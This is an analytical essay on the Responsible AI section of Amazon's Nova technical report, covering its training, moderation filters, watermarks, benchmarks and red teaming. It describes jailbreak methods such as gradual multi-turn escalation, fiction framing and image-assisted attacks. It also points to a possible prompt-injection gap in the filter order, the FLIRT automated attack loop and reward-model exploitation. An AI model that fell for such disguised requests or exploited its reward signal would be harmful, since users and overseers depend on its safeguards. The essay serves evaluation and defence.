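# The Responsible AI Section of Amazon's Nova Technical Report

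## The Nova report and Amazon's eight responsible AI dimensions

Amazon Nova is a family of generative AI models that Amazon launched in December 2024. Businesses use them through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that lets customers send prompts to models running on Amazon's computers. Amazon published *The Amazon Nova Family of Models: Technical Report and Model Card* (the Nova report) alongside the models. Most of the report covers the models' capabilities and speed. Section 5, "Responsible AI", describes how Amazon wanted the models to behave, how it trained them to do so, and how it tested them.

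### The five models and where they stand

AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova foundation models available today in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) introduced five models on 3 December 2024. Nova Micro takes text and returns text. Nova Lite and Nova Pro also accept images and video but return only text; Lite is cheaper, and Pro is more capable. Nova Canvas generates images, and Nova Reel generates video from a text prompt and an optional starting image.

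Of the five models, Micro, Lite and Pro still run. Canvas and Reel reached their end of life on 30 September 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, and requests to them now fail unless a customer has a private arrangement. AWS had moved both to "Legacy" status, which shuts out new customers, six months earlier. As of early November 2026, AWS listed none of the other three as retired or as having a retirement date. Their product pages, AWS's *Nova Micro*, *Nova Lite* and *Nova Pro*, give their status as "Active", and AWS's policy is to keep a model in Legacy for at least six months before switching it off.

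The "Active" status is probably an overstatement. AWS defines it to mean that the provider is still working on that version, but Amazon released a successor generation a year ago (AWS, *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). On 28 July 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun winding down most of its flagship Nova models. Relaying the report, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026) listed Reel, Canvas and two later models, Premier and Omni. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) said some staff called the new arrangement "keep the lights on" mode, meaning that Amazon would keep supporting existing customers but put its development effort elsewhere.

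The retirement dates are official, but the account of an internal shift comes from people inside Amazon who spoke to a reporter. eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) makes this distinction, which no longer matters much for Canvas and Reel but still matters a little for the other three. The Nova products that eWEEK listed as reportedly still in development include Nova 2 Lite but none of the 2024 models. Amazon replied publicly, in MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026), that its portfolio changes with customers' needs and that it helps them migrate.

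The resources went to the Frontier Model Research team under Pieter Abbeel, who came to Amazon through its 2024 deal with the robotics startup Covariant. On 1 December 2026 the team released Ergo, which Amazon (2026) presents as an open-weights model for software engineering and for agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model Amazon has developed in-house, according to the TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Ergo is not a Nova model, and the Nova report does not cover it. Not everything in that report would apply to Ergo, because some of Nova's safeguards are filters that Amazon runs around the model, and customers who download a model's weights and run them on their own hardware do not get such filters automatically.

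### A technical report that doubles as a model card

A model card is a document in which a developer states what a model is for, how it was built and how it performed in tests. It is meant to help outsiders judge whether the model suits their purpose and hold the developer to what it has stated. AWS also publishes shorter "service cards" for customers, which it describes as a single place to find a service's intended uses, limits, responsible AI design choices and advice on getting good performance. Micro, Lite and Pro share one service card, while Canvas and Reel have one each.

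Section 5 of the Nova report describes Amazon's practices in late 2024. People often cite the report as a 2025 paper, which is misleading because that date belongs to the arXiv copy. Amazon submitted the report to arXiv, the public server for research papers, on 17 March 2025, and its arXiv number dates from June 2025. But the web pages in the report's bibliography carry access dates of 20 and 29 November 2024, and Amazon promises a tool for "soon after launch". When Amazon (2025) published a report on Nova Premier on 30 April 2025, it called it an addendum to the Nova report and gave an address for the original on its own research site.

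Section 5 follows the evaluations of Canvas, Reel and the text models, and comes just before a description of the computers Amazon trained them on. The abstract lists results for general ability, work as an agent, handling of long inputs, adaptation to particular uses, speed and human ratings, but not for safety. Its only reference to safety is a sentence saying that Amazon built the models responsibly.

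The pages just before Section 5 report how often people preferred Reel's videos to a competitor's. Amazon used about 700 prompts, had three people judge each pair of videos, and went with the majority. On consistency, Reel beat Runway's Gen3 Alpha 67.0% of the time and lost 23.9%. Section 5 names the safety benchmarks Amazon used and gives the size of several other tests, but it contains no safety scores, so a reader can't find out how often Reel made a video that it should have refused to make.

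### The eight dimensions

Amazon groups its aims under eight dimensions of responsible AI. These are AWS's general scheme rather than one devised for Nova, and the service cards for its Titan models use the same eight.

| Dimension | What Amazon means by it |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Taking into account how a system affects different groups of people with a stake in it |
| Explainability | Being able to make sense of what a system produces, and to assess it |
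| Privacy and security | Acquiring, handling and guarding data and models properly |
| Safety | Stopping a system from producing harmful material, and people from misusing it |
| Controllability | Having ways to watch what a system does and to change its course |
| Veracity and robustness | Getting correct answers, including when the input is strange or hostile |
| Governance | Building good practice into the whole supply chain, from the company that provides the AI to the one that deploys it |
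| Transparency | Giving people what they need to decide whether and how to deal with an AI system |

Amazon says five of the eight dimensions govern how the models behave: safety, fairness, veracity and robustness, controllability, and privacy and security. It pursued these partly through alignment training, which follows the main learning phase and steers a model towards the behaviour its developer wants. The other three have more to do with tools and company practice, such as design reviews for governance and watermarks for transparency.

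Amazon's definitions differ widely in how much they require. Amazon defines safety and veracity as results, so in principle someone could count the failures. It defines fairness as an activity, and a company could consider the impact on different groups at length and still sell a model that served one of them badly. Controllability requires that mechanisms exist, but the definition doesn't specify how well they have to work. These differences would matter less if Amazon had published targets with the definitions.

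Several of the dimensions apply even to an ordinary prompt, such as a parent asking, "How much paracetamol is too much for a seven-year-old?" Veracity matters most obviously, since the answer depends on the child's weight and the strength of the medicine, and a wrong number could cause serious harm. Safety matters for the same reason, and also because someone who meant to hurt a child or themselves could ask the same question. Fairness means that a parent who asks in Spanish or in shaky English should get an equally good answer. If the parent adds the child's name and medical history, privacy matters too. If a pharmacy chain built the chatbot on Nova Pro, controllability includes the chain's ability to make it send all dosing questions to a pharmacist.

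Here safety and veracity can conflict. The most accurate answer includes the number, but the most cautious one leaves it out, and a worried parent gets a refusal. This is a real risk because AWS's *Responsible use*, a page in the user guide for the first Nova generation, lists self-harm and the use of dangerous substances among the subjects that Amazon moderates. Amazon clearly knew about the problem, since it describes studies of helpfulness and harmfulness that it ran to choose training examples, and automated tests for "false refusals", where a model turns away a harmless request. But the Nova report gives no order of priority among the eight dimensions and no rule for cases where two of them conflict.

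### From dimensions to design objectives

An engineer cannot tell from a one-line definition which answers to reward, so Amazon turned the dimensions into what it calls "detailed design objectives". These guide its decisions about a model from the first data collection to the filters that run after release. Amazon drew on laws and regulations, voluntary frameworks and its commitments to customers to write the objectives. Various people inside the company then reviewed them, and Amazon says it will keep revising them as it talks to outside experts.

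Amazon trains a model towards these objectives, then tests it with fixed sets of prompts and by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses. If, for example, a tester finds that the model will explain how to write malware when the request is framed as a scene in a novel, Amazon collects examples with a similar meaning, adds them to the next round of training, and tests again.

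This is a sensible way to work, but its value depends heavily on what the objectives are. Amazon did not publish them in the report, nor did it say how many there are, give an example, or state the score a model needs to meet one. A fairness objective might only forbid slurs, or it might require the model to refuse requests at equal rates across dialects, and both would fit the definition. Without the text of the objectives, outsiders trying to check Amazon's work would have to guess what it was aiming for.

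The closest public substitute is the user guide. AWS writes there that it developed "guidelines" for each dimension, in a sentence so close to the one about design objectives that the two are probably the same thing under different names. It then gives a partial list of what it moderates, namely content that glorifies, facilitates or promotes:

- dangerous activities, self-harm and dangerous substances
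- the use or trade of controlled drugs, tobacco and alcohol
- violence and gore
- child abuse, including sexual abuse material
- cruelty to animals and animal trafficking
- certain kinds of misinformation
- malware and other help with cybercrime
- disrespect, discrimination and stereotyping
- insults, obscenity, pornography, and hate symbols or groups
- full nudity outside science, education or reference
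- bias against demographic groups

That list is more concrete than anything in Section 5, but it is a content policy. It covers safety and parts of fairness, but little of other dimensions such as explainability or controllability. The entry on misinformation covers only claims that accuse people of deliberate deception, undermine a credible institution, or endanger health or livelihoods. An invented quotation or a wrong date would usually fall outside it. The list doesn't name chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although Amazon hired specialists to test the models on them. AWS warns that the list is incomplete, so their absence is not evidence that Amazon left them out of training.

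On the same page, AWS describes safety as a responsibility it shares with customers. It asks businesses to check outputs for accuracy and suitability before showing them to anyone, and says that those using Nova for consequential decisions must add their own human oversight and testing. In the paracetamol example, the parent's safety therefore depends a good deal on the pharmacy chain's checks.

### Outside commitments and "responsible scaling"

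Amazon also points to its outside commitments and partnerships. In 2023 it signed the White House's voluntary commitments on the safe, secure and transparent development of AI. It took part in the AI safety summits in the UK and Seoul, and committed to the G7 Hiroshima process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by leading AI developers, and to the older and broader Partnership on AI, and it attends forums run by US agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had also begun a partnership with METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, to "enrich" its objectives for controllability. The report has no details of what METR would do or whether it had examined any Nova model.

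Most of this list appears in a paragraph headed "Our commitment to Responsible Scaling". In AI safety, that phrase normally refers to a policy in which the developer names in advance the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release with its current safeguards, tests for them as its models grow, and says what it will do if it finds one. Amazon's paragraph starts from the same premise, that risks rise along with capabilities, whether the gains come from more data, bigger models or new designs. It then lists the pledges and partnerships. It sets no thresholds or tests that a model has to pass, and describes no circumstances in which Amazon would delay a release.

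By Amazon's account, the White House pledge led it to bring in outside firms to red-team the models. But a commitment to outside testing is much weaker than a commitment to act on what the testers find. Amazon put thresholds for severe risks in writing only in 2025, in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, when the Nova models were already on sale.

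## How the models were trained and filtered

In late 2024, Amazon had not published thresholds for severe risks, so the safety of the Nova models depended on how Amazon trained them and on the filters it ran around them. The Nova report covers both in about a page. It names well-known training methods without explaining them, and Amazon may have departed from the standard versions in ways the report doesn't mention.

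### Pretraining and personal data

Micro, Lite and Pro are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Amazon first pretrained them, which means training them to predict what comes next in a very large body of material. It used licensed data, its own data, open-source datasets and, "where appropriate", publicly available data. The material covered more than 200 languages, with emphasis on 15, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.

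Amazon says it curated this data with the five behavioural dimensions in mind, but doesn't say whether that meant removing dangerous material or only adding more desirable material. The difference matters because a model trained on a recipe for a nerve agent may still be tricked into reciting it, even if it later learned to refuse. That is hard to do if the recipe was never in the training data.

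Amazon is slightly more specific about personal data. It removed or de-identified "certain types" of it "when feasible". De-identifying usually means something like replacing a name with a placeholder. Amazon doesn't list the types or explain what made removal infeasible, so a person whose phone number is in an old forum post can't tell whether Nova trained on it. Amazon also doesn't give the size of the dataset before or after filtering.

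### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but answering questions and declining them when appropriate are different skills. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) begins to teach these skills. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and adjust the model to make those answers more likely.

For Nova, this material included responsible AI (RAI) demonstrations, examples of the conduct Amazon wanted under each dimension. Some had a single prompt and answer, and others were whole conversations. The conversations matter because people can approach a harmful request gradually. Someone might ask for help with a crime novel, then for more realism in the burglary scene, and only in the fifth message for a way to defeat a particular alarm. A model trained only on one-off requests might treat the fifth message as more help with the novel. Amazon also made the demonstrations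 in several languages, which it doesn't name, because a model that has learned to refuse something in English won't always refuse it in Korean.

Developers then have to decide how much of the training set should consist of such examples. If there are too few, the model helps with things it shouldn't, but if there are too many, it may refuse harmless requests, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process on a server. Amazon says it ran "helpfulness/harmfulness studies" to choose the mix. It probably did something like training several copies of a model on different mixes, then counting how many harmful requests each one answered and how many harmless ones it refused. But Amazon doesn't describe the studies or give the final proportions or the number of demonstrations, so readers can't tell how much helpfulness it was willing to give up.

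### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

SFT shows a model good answers, but not which of two passable answers is better. To teach that, Amazon collected human preferences. Developers usually ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, then use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers.

The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

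P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the predictions fit the choices people made.

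### PPO and DPO

Amazon then trained the Nova models on human preferences with "methods like" Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It groups this stage under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

PPO needs a reward model to score the language model's answers. PPO compares each score with the score predicted for that prompt, then makes the language model more likely to write similar answers if the score was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once the probability of a word has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with. Without that penalty, the language model tends to learn answers that exploit flaws in the reward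 model. For example, if the people who made the comparisons slightly preferred long answers, the language model might learn to write needlessly long ones.

DPO skips the separate reward model and learns directly from the pairs. For each pair, it tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

In this formula:

- x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l is the one they rejected (w and l stand for "win" and "lose").
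- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Developers average the loss over all the pairs. The formula is Bradley-Terry again, with β × log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. An answer scores well if the model is more likely than the reference model to give it.

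At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the bracket comes to about 1.39, multiplying by β gives 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but in its basic form it learns only from answer pairs collected beforehand. PPO scores new answers as the model changes, so it can correct unwanted behavior that develops during training. Using both is reasonable, but Amazon doesn't say which method it used for Micro, Lite or Pro, or how many comparisons it collected.

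### A separate reward model for responsible AI

Amazon also provided an "RAI-specific reward model", probably because people who judge answers for general quality reward detail and directness, which are undesirable when someone asks how to poison a neighbour. A second model, trained on judgements about safety and the other dimensions, can give such answers lower scores.

Amazon doesn't disclose the rule it used to combine the two scores, though that rule could determine how the model behaves. Suppose that, for the parent asking about paracetamol, the general reward model gives 2 to an answer with the dose and 0 to a refusal, while the RAI reward model gives 0 to the answer and 1 to the refusal. If the scores are added, the answer scores higher, 2 to 1. If the RAI score counts three times as much, the refusal scores higher, 3 to 2. Depending on the rule, the same human judgements could therefore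 train the model to help the parent or to refuse. Amazon could also have applied the RAI score only to risky prompts.

Amazon publishes no safety measurements from before and after any of these stages, so the report doesn't show how much of Nova's safety comes from training and how much from the filters.

### Moderation while the models run

Training makes bad answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so Amazon also built separate moderation models. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the steps for the text models. First, a filter checks the prompt. The service may then add material the customer has asked it to use, such as passages from a company's documents. The model writes its answer, and another filter checks it before the user gets the result.

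This is why Amazon calls moderation a first and last line of defence. The input filter looks for malicious, insecure or illegal material and for attempts to bypass the model's training, known as jailbreaks and prompt injections. The output filter checks the answer against Amazon's RAI objectives. Amazon can also respond to a new jailbreak much faster by updating a filter than by retraining and retesting Nova Pro.

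In the published order, the system adds text from a customer's documents to the prompt after the input filter has run, which may be a weak point. If an attacker hid an instruction in one of those documents, the model's training and the output filter would have to stop it. Amazon may well check this text too, but its published steps don't include such a check.

Filters probably mattered more for the image and video models. Amazon's G7 report describes both SFT and RLHF for the text models, but the AWS service cards for the visual models, *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) and *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025), mention only SFT. In both systems, a prompt that set off the input filter never reached the main model. AWS gives "the president at a KKK rally" as a prompt that would get an error message from Canvas. Bedrock separately checked user-uploaded images for child sexual abuse material by comparing them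 with fingerprints of known material or running a classifier. It blocked any apparent match and could report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

### Settings that approved customers can change

When the Nova models came out, a business could do little about repeated refusals. AWS recommends rewording the prompt in its user guide, but this is poor advice when the subject itself causes the refusal, for example when a security firm wants a sample phishing email for staff training.

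On 21 October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced another option. Customers with an approved business use can adjust moderation in four domains, and AWS's *Teaching models to forget* explains what each one covers:

| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Safety | Dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances |
| Sensitive content | Profanity, nudity and bullying |
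| Fairness | Bias and culture |
| Security | Malware and malicious content |

The option changes both the refusals a model learned in training and the output filter. Some controls stay fixed for everyone, including those that protect children and privacy. At launch, AWS offered the option only for Lite and Pro, in one US region, and customers had to apply through their account manager. Canvas and Reel had no equivalent option, and customers could not configure or turn off those models' filters.

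Vetting customers is a sensible compromise, since a film studio and a children's homework app need different limits. But AWS hasn't published how it decides whom to approve or how many customers it has approved. Any safety score for Nova Pro now describes the default version, and some businesses may be running one with looser limits.

### Data protection, internal reviews and explainability

Privacy and security depend partly on training, but Amazon also restricts access to the training data, the finished weights and the different versions of each model. These restrictions also matter for safety, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without Amazon's filters.

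According to AWS, Bedrock doesn't store or review customers' prompts or the models' answers, share them with other customers, or use them to train Nova. It encrypts customer data in storage and in transit, and customers can supply their own encryption keys. These promises also make safety work harder, because if Amazon doesn't look at real conversations, it has to find most of the models' failures through its own tests and customers' complaints.

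For governance, Amazon relies on internal reviews. It uses a "working-backwards" process, which means designing the product around what the customer needs. Responsible AI specialists advise on the design and later assess what the engineers built. Amazon's G7 report adds that a central Responsible AI Governance team coordinates policy, and that other teams write requirements for the engineers and assess their progress. The Nova report does not say whether any of these people can stop a launch, which is the detail that would matter most.

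Amazon says it used "various explainable AI methods" during development to understand the models and guide its decisions about alignment, but it doesn't name the methods or give an example of what it learned. It also refers customers to Clarify, an AWS tool for explaining predictions. AWS closed Clarify to new customers in 2026, according to Barking Iguana's *Proving Where AI Content Came From*, an undated blog post written with AI assistance.

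The Canvas service card suggests that customers use another Amazon model to turn the prompt and the image into lists of numbers, then measure how close the two lists are. This helps catch a picture of a dog when someone asked for a cat, but it doesn't explain why the model drew a dog, which is what most people would want from an explanation.

### Watermarks and content credentials

For transparency, Amazon adds a watermark to every Canvas image and Reel video as the model generates it. The watermark is a faint pattern that software can detect but people can't see. Amazon made it more robust to rotation, resizing, flipping and colour inversion. In videos, it appears in every frame and is designed to survive H.264, a very common form of video compression. The Nova Technical Report gives no detection rates for any of these edits and doesn't mention cropping or screenshots, both common on social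 media.

Canvas images also carried metadata in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body. The metadata records the model, the platform and the type of task, and anyone can read it with a free online tool. Reel videos did not carry this metadata at launch. AWS News' *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* (2025) reported that Amazon added it to Reel 1.1 videos generated from 17 June 2025 onwards.

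The two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. Metadata holds more information, but anyone can strip it from the file, and many websites do so automatically. The watermark is part of the picture itself, so it is harder to lose, but reading it requires Amazon's detector.

Amazon promised to release an API, a way for other software to query the detector, "soon after launch" so that "anyone" could check Nova content. The API would cover images and videos and return a confidence score instead of a plain yes or no, and the score would reflect how heavily someone had edited the content. AWS (2024) had already released a detector for images from Amazon's older Titan Image Generator.

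The API appeared, but in a narrower form than Amazon had promised. As of August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model* described a detector that worked on Canvas and Titan images, through an API or the Bedrock website. It was still a "preview" nearly two years after the launch, and ran in only two US regions. Programmers who wanted to use the API had to install a special version of Amazon's software tools. The instructions for the website list only JPG and PNG as accepted file types and describe two possible results, watermark detected or not detected, with no score. They don't mention video, although the Reel service card refers to a "detection solution" that can check for the watermark.

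It is unclear whether the detector still works. Canvas has shut down, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists 30 June 2026 as the retirement date for the last Titan image model. The blog Barking Iguana, writing after both dates, found no detection instructions in the Bedrock user guide. That conflicts with the August page, so either AWS has since removed the instructions or the blog missed them. Images from Canvas will keep circulating, and if the detector is gone, the public has no documented way to read their watermarks.

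## How Amazon tested the models

Amazon tests the Nova models partly with static benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts that engineers can run on each new version to see whether it has improved. Red teams then look for failures that the fixed prompts miss.

### Three public benchmarks

For its static tests, Amazon names three public benchmarks: BOLD, RealToxicityPrompts and MM-SafetyBench.

BOLD tests fairness, and most of the people who built it worked at Amazon. For *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) took 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia, each six to nine words long, such as "An animator is an artist who". The model finishes each sentence, and software scores the result for toxicity, positive or negative feeling, and whether it leans towards male or female words. The openings cover 43 groups across profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. BOLD is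 designed to show whether a model writes worse things about some groups than about others, so a single nasty sentence proves little.

BOLD's coverage is uneven. It has 10,195 sentence openings about professions but only 639 about religion, and those about gender feature only actors and actresses. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that BOLD is entirely in English and may carry over Wikipedia's biases. BOLD also tests how a model finishes sentences, while Nova's customers mostly ask it to do things. A model that treats groups evenly when finishing sentences could still give worse advice to someone who writes in a dialect.

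RealToxicityPrompts works in a similar way but tests for abusive language. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it by collecting 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and cutting each in half. They had models continue each opening half 25 times and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a widely used tool that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. GPT-3, then a new model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of toxic openings and 50% of harmless ones.

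Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", or that uses African American English. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 outputs from an older model by hand, they agreed with Perspective 80% of the time. A developer who only tried to lower this score might end up with a model that avoids talking about gay people. BOLD probably wouldn't reveal this problem, because sexual orientation isn't one of its domains.

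*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a related picture makes a model answer a question that it would otherwise refuse. It is for models that accept images, which among the Nova text models are Lite and Pro. It has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, including fraud, hate speech and malware, each paired with three images. On the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 41% with text alone to 72% with the most effective kind of image.

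Almost a quarter of those questions ask for legal, financial or health advice. Liu and colleagues included them because they considered such subjects beyond a model's expertise, and LLaVA failed about nine in ten of the health questions even without a picture. A developer could improve that result by training its model to refuse ordinary questions, such as a parent's question about paracetamol. Newer tests separate such cases better. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), for example, labels each case by the severity of the harm and by how well the text and the image each hide it.

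All three benchmarks Amazon chose score text, so they can't test the images and videos that Canvas and Reel generate. They also cover only some of the five behavioural dimensions. For instance, BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts don't check whether an answer is true.

### Amazon's private benchmarks

Amazon also built its own benchmarks. Its data annotation team wrote examples for each responsible AI dimension, and Amazon brought in specialists to collect hostile prompts in areas such as security and controllability. The examples include single requests and longer conversations, in several languages and media.

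When an evaluation or a red team found a new weakness, Amazon added it to the benchmarks. This makes it harder for a model to do well just by learning a fixed set of questions, and it shows whether an old problem has come back. But it also makes scores hard to compare over time, because a fall from 96% to 93% might mean that the model got worse or that the test got harder. Amazon also put examples similar to the failures into later training, so a good score on old weaknesses is weaker evidence that the model can resist attacks nobody has thought of yet.

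Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*, published on Amazon's research blog the day after the launch, gives the fullest description of the testing. It lists the languages in the private benchmarks as English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese, Hindi and Arabic. Amazon emphasised 15 languages in pretraining, and six are missing from the list: Dutch, Hebrew, Korean, Russian, Simplified Chinese and Turkish. Amazon may have tested these in some other way, but a Turkish bank choosing a chatbot would have good reason to run its own tests.

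Amazon Science also lists public datasets that Amazon developed or helped develop. One of them, LLM-PIEval, contains hostile instructions hidden in documents that a model retrieves while answering an ordinary question. Nova's input filter may miss this kind of attack. Amazon presents LLM-PIEval as a contribution to the field and doesn't say whether it ran Nova on the dataset.

### Scores for capability but not for safety

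The Nova report contains no score for BOLD, RealToxicityPrompts, MM-SafetyBench or any of the private benchmarks. It also doesn't state what score Amazon would have considered good enough.

Amazon was much more open about capability. Its tables compare Nova with rival models on dozens of measures, often with a margin of error. For tests where each answer is simply right or wrong, Amazon calculated the margin like this:

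margin = 1.96 × √( S × (1 − S) / N )

In the formula, S is the score as a fraction and N is the number of questions. Nova Pro scored 89.0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The formula gives a margin of 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 94%.

Amazon could have used the same formula for safety, since a model either answers a forbidden request or doesn't. It is reasonable to keep some details private, because publishing a private benchmark's prompts would spoil it and publishing successful attacks would help attackers. But these reasons don't apply to a percentage score on BOLD, a dataset anyone can download.

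### Red teaming inside Amazon

Amazon's reason for red teaming is that static benchmarks mostly test "plain" intent, where the user openly asks for something prohibited. People who want malware have often learned not to ask that way. They disguise the request, and a model that reliably refuses the open version may answer the disguised one. (MM-SafetyBench partly crosses this line, since it uses pictures to get around refusals.)

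Amazon's internal team of trained data analysts and subject specialists regularly attacked the models across all the dimensions. By Amazon's count, the team found or developed more than 300 techniques. It tried them alone and in combination, in several languages, and with text and images separately and together. The team rated each variation on whether it produced a prohibited response, how likely it was to succeed and how new it was to that version of the model. Amazon used the failures from each round to guide the next stage of development.

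According to Amazon Science, the team started with prompts that a model had refused, then disguised them and tried again. This design is good because it isolates the effect of the disguise. If a model refuses 100 undisguised requests but answers 15 of them when they are disguised, the team knows that the model can detect the subject but fails to detect it in those 15 disguised versions.

The 300 techniques show how hard the team tried, but Amazon doesn't publish how many worked on the first version of Nova Pro or how many still worked on the version it released.

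### What the outside partners tested

Amazon named four outside partners and used their feedback while developing the models, so some of their findings may describe versions that customers never saw. Amazon doesn't say whether the partners retested the finished models, which of the five models each partner examined, or whether the runtime filters were on. The filters matter because a dangerous answer is a much smaller problem if a filter catches it before it reaches the user.

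ActiveFence did the broadest testing, writing more than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. Some were meant to elicit harmful content, others to manipulate the models or extract sensitive information. Each category had about 485 prompts on average, enough to detect whether a model handles, say, extremism much worse than hate speech. If a model failed 5% of the prompts in a category of that size, Amazon's formula would give a margin of error of about two percentage points.

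Amazon gives no failure rate for any category. The account by ActiveFence, which has since renamed itself Alice, is mostly about speed. Berger (2025), in *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models*, writes that a mix of manual and automatic testing reduced six to eight weeks of work to hours or days. The firm later tested Nova Premier too, and Alice's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026) calls that model safer than its competitors but gives no figure. Both accounts are marketing by a company that Amazon hired, and they add very little evidence.

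The other three partners tested whether the models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A low failure rate in these tests isn't necessarily reassuring, because one very useful answer could matter more than hundreds of harmless ones.

Deloitte's team, formerly the firm Gryphon Scientific, asked the model 30 questions about scientific knowledge and reasoning that could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. It judged whether the answers were scientifically accurate and whether they would help someone planning harm. It needed both judgements because a confident but wrong answer might waste an attacker's time, and an accurate one might contain only textbook information.

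Deloitte then followed up on the questions that had drawn "potentially concerning information". The wording implies there were some, but Amazon doesn't say how many or what the follow-up found. Experts can read thirty answers closely, but thirty is too few to estimate a rate. If three answers had been worrying, the formula would give 10% plus or minus 10.7 points. That range starts below zero, a sign that the formula doesn't suit such a small test.

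The Gomes Group, a chemistry and AI lab at Carnegie Mellon University, combined automated tests with two scenarios it ran by hand. The automated tests used one set of 39 hazardous chemicals, including controlled drugs and chemical weapons agents, and another of 362 common chemicals. For the common ones, the group asked about the NFPA diamond, the coloured label that shows American firefighters how dangerous a substance is. It used 1,810 prompts, or five per chemical, and compared single questions with longer conversations.

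Amazon comes closest to publishing a result for this part of the work, saying that accuracy was consistent between the two formats. It doesn't say how high the accuracy was, so the answers could have been consistently wrong. Knowing hazard ratings is also mostly a good thing, since a warehouse manager might need them. The tests on the 39 hazardous chemicals probably reveal more about misuse, but Amazon reports no outcome from those or from the two scenarios.

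Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses national security risks, studied whether the models could help a non-state group obtain or use radiological or nuclear material. Eight experts in two teams first worked through two scenarios, drawing up and refining plans over a six-hour cycle. The firm then ran prompt-and-response tests and "uplift" studies, which normally compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

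An exercise like this can uncover things that a list of questions would miss, such as whether a model helps people notice a flaw in their plan. But with two teams and two scenarios, one unusually capable expert could change the outcome, and experts may gain less from a model than beginners would. Amazon doesn't say how the plans turned out or whether the uplift studies found any uplift. Amazon later had Nemesys review its CBRN tests of Nova Premier. Some biology scores for Nova Pro also became public, for example in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

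Amazon Science writes that outside companies also helped develop ways to test the models' capacity for deception. The Nova report lists four partners but doesn't credit any of them with this work, and it describes no such test.

### Automated red teaming with FLIRT

People are slow and expensive red-teamers, and Amazon wanted to repeat the attacks whenever a model changed. It adapted FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming), a method that its own researchers had developed. As Amazon describes it, the process has four steps:

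1. Human testers supply seed prompts that may lead to a violation of one of the dimensions.
2. A separate language model, the "red-LM", gets some of these as examples, along with instructions, and writes new prompts.
3. Amazon runs the new prompts on the model under test and checks the responses.
4. The prompts that produced a prohibited response become examples for the next round.

Amazon repeats this a set number of times for each category. The red-LM needs no retraining between rounds because it learns from the examples in its prompt. It can write attacks in several languages and media, or spread an attack over a conversation.

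*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), the original paper, reports results for Stable Diffusion, a much older image model. Its attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for an earlier automated method. On versions with extra safety features, the rates were about 60% and 20%. These figures don't show how often FLIRT succeeded against Canvas or any other Nova model.

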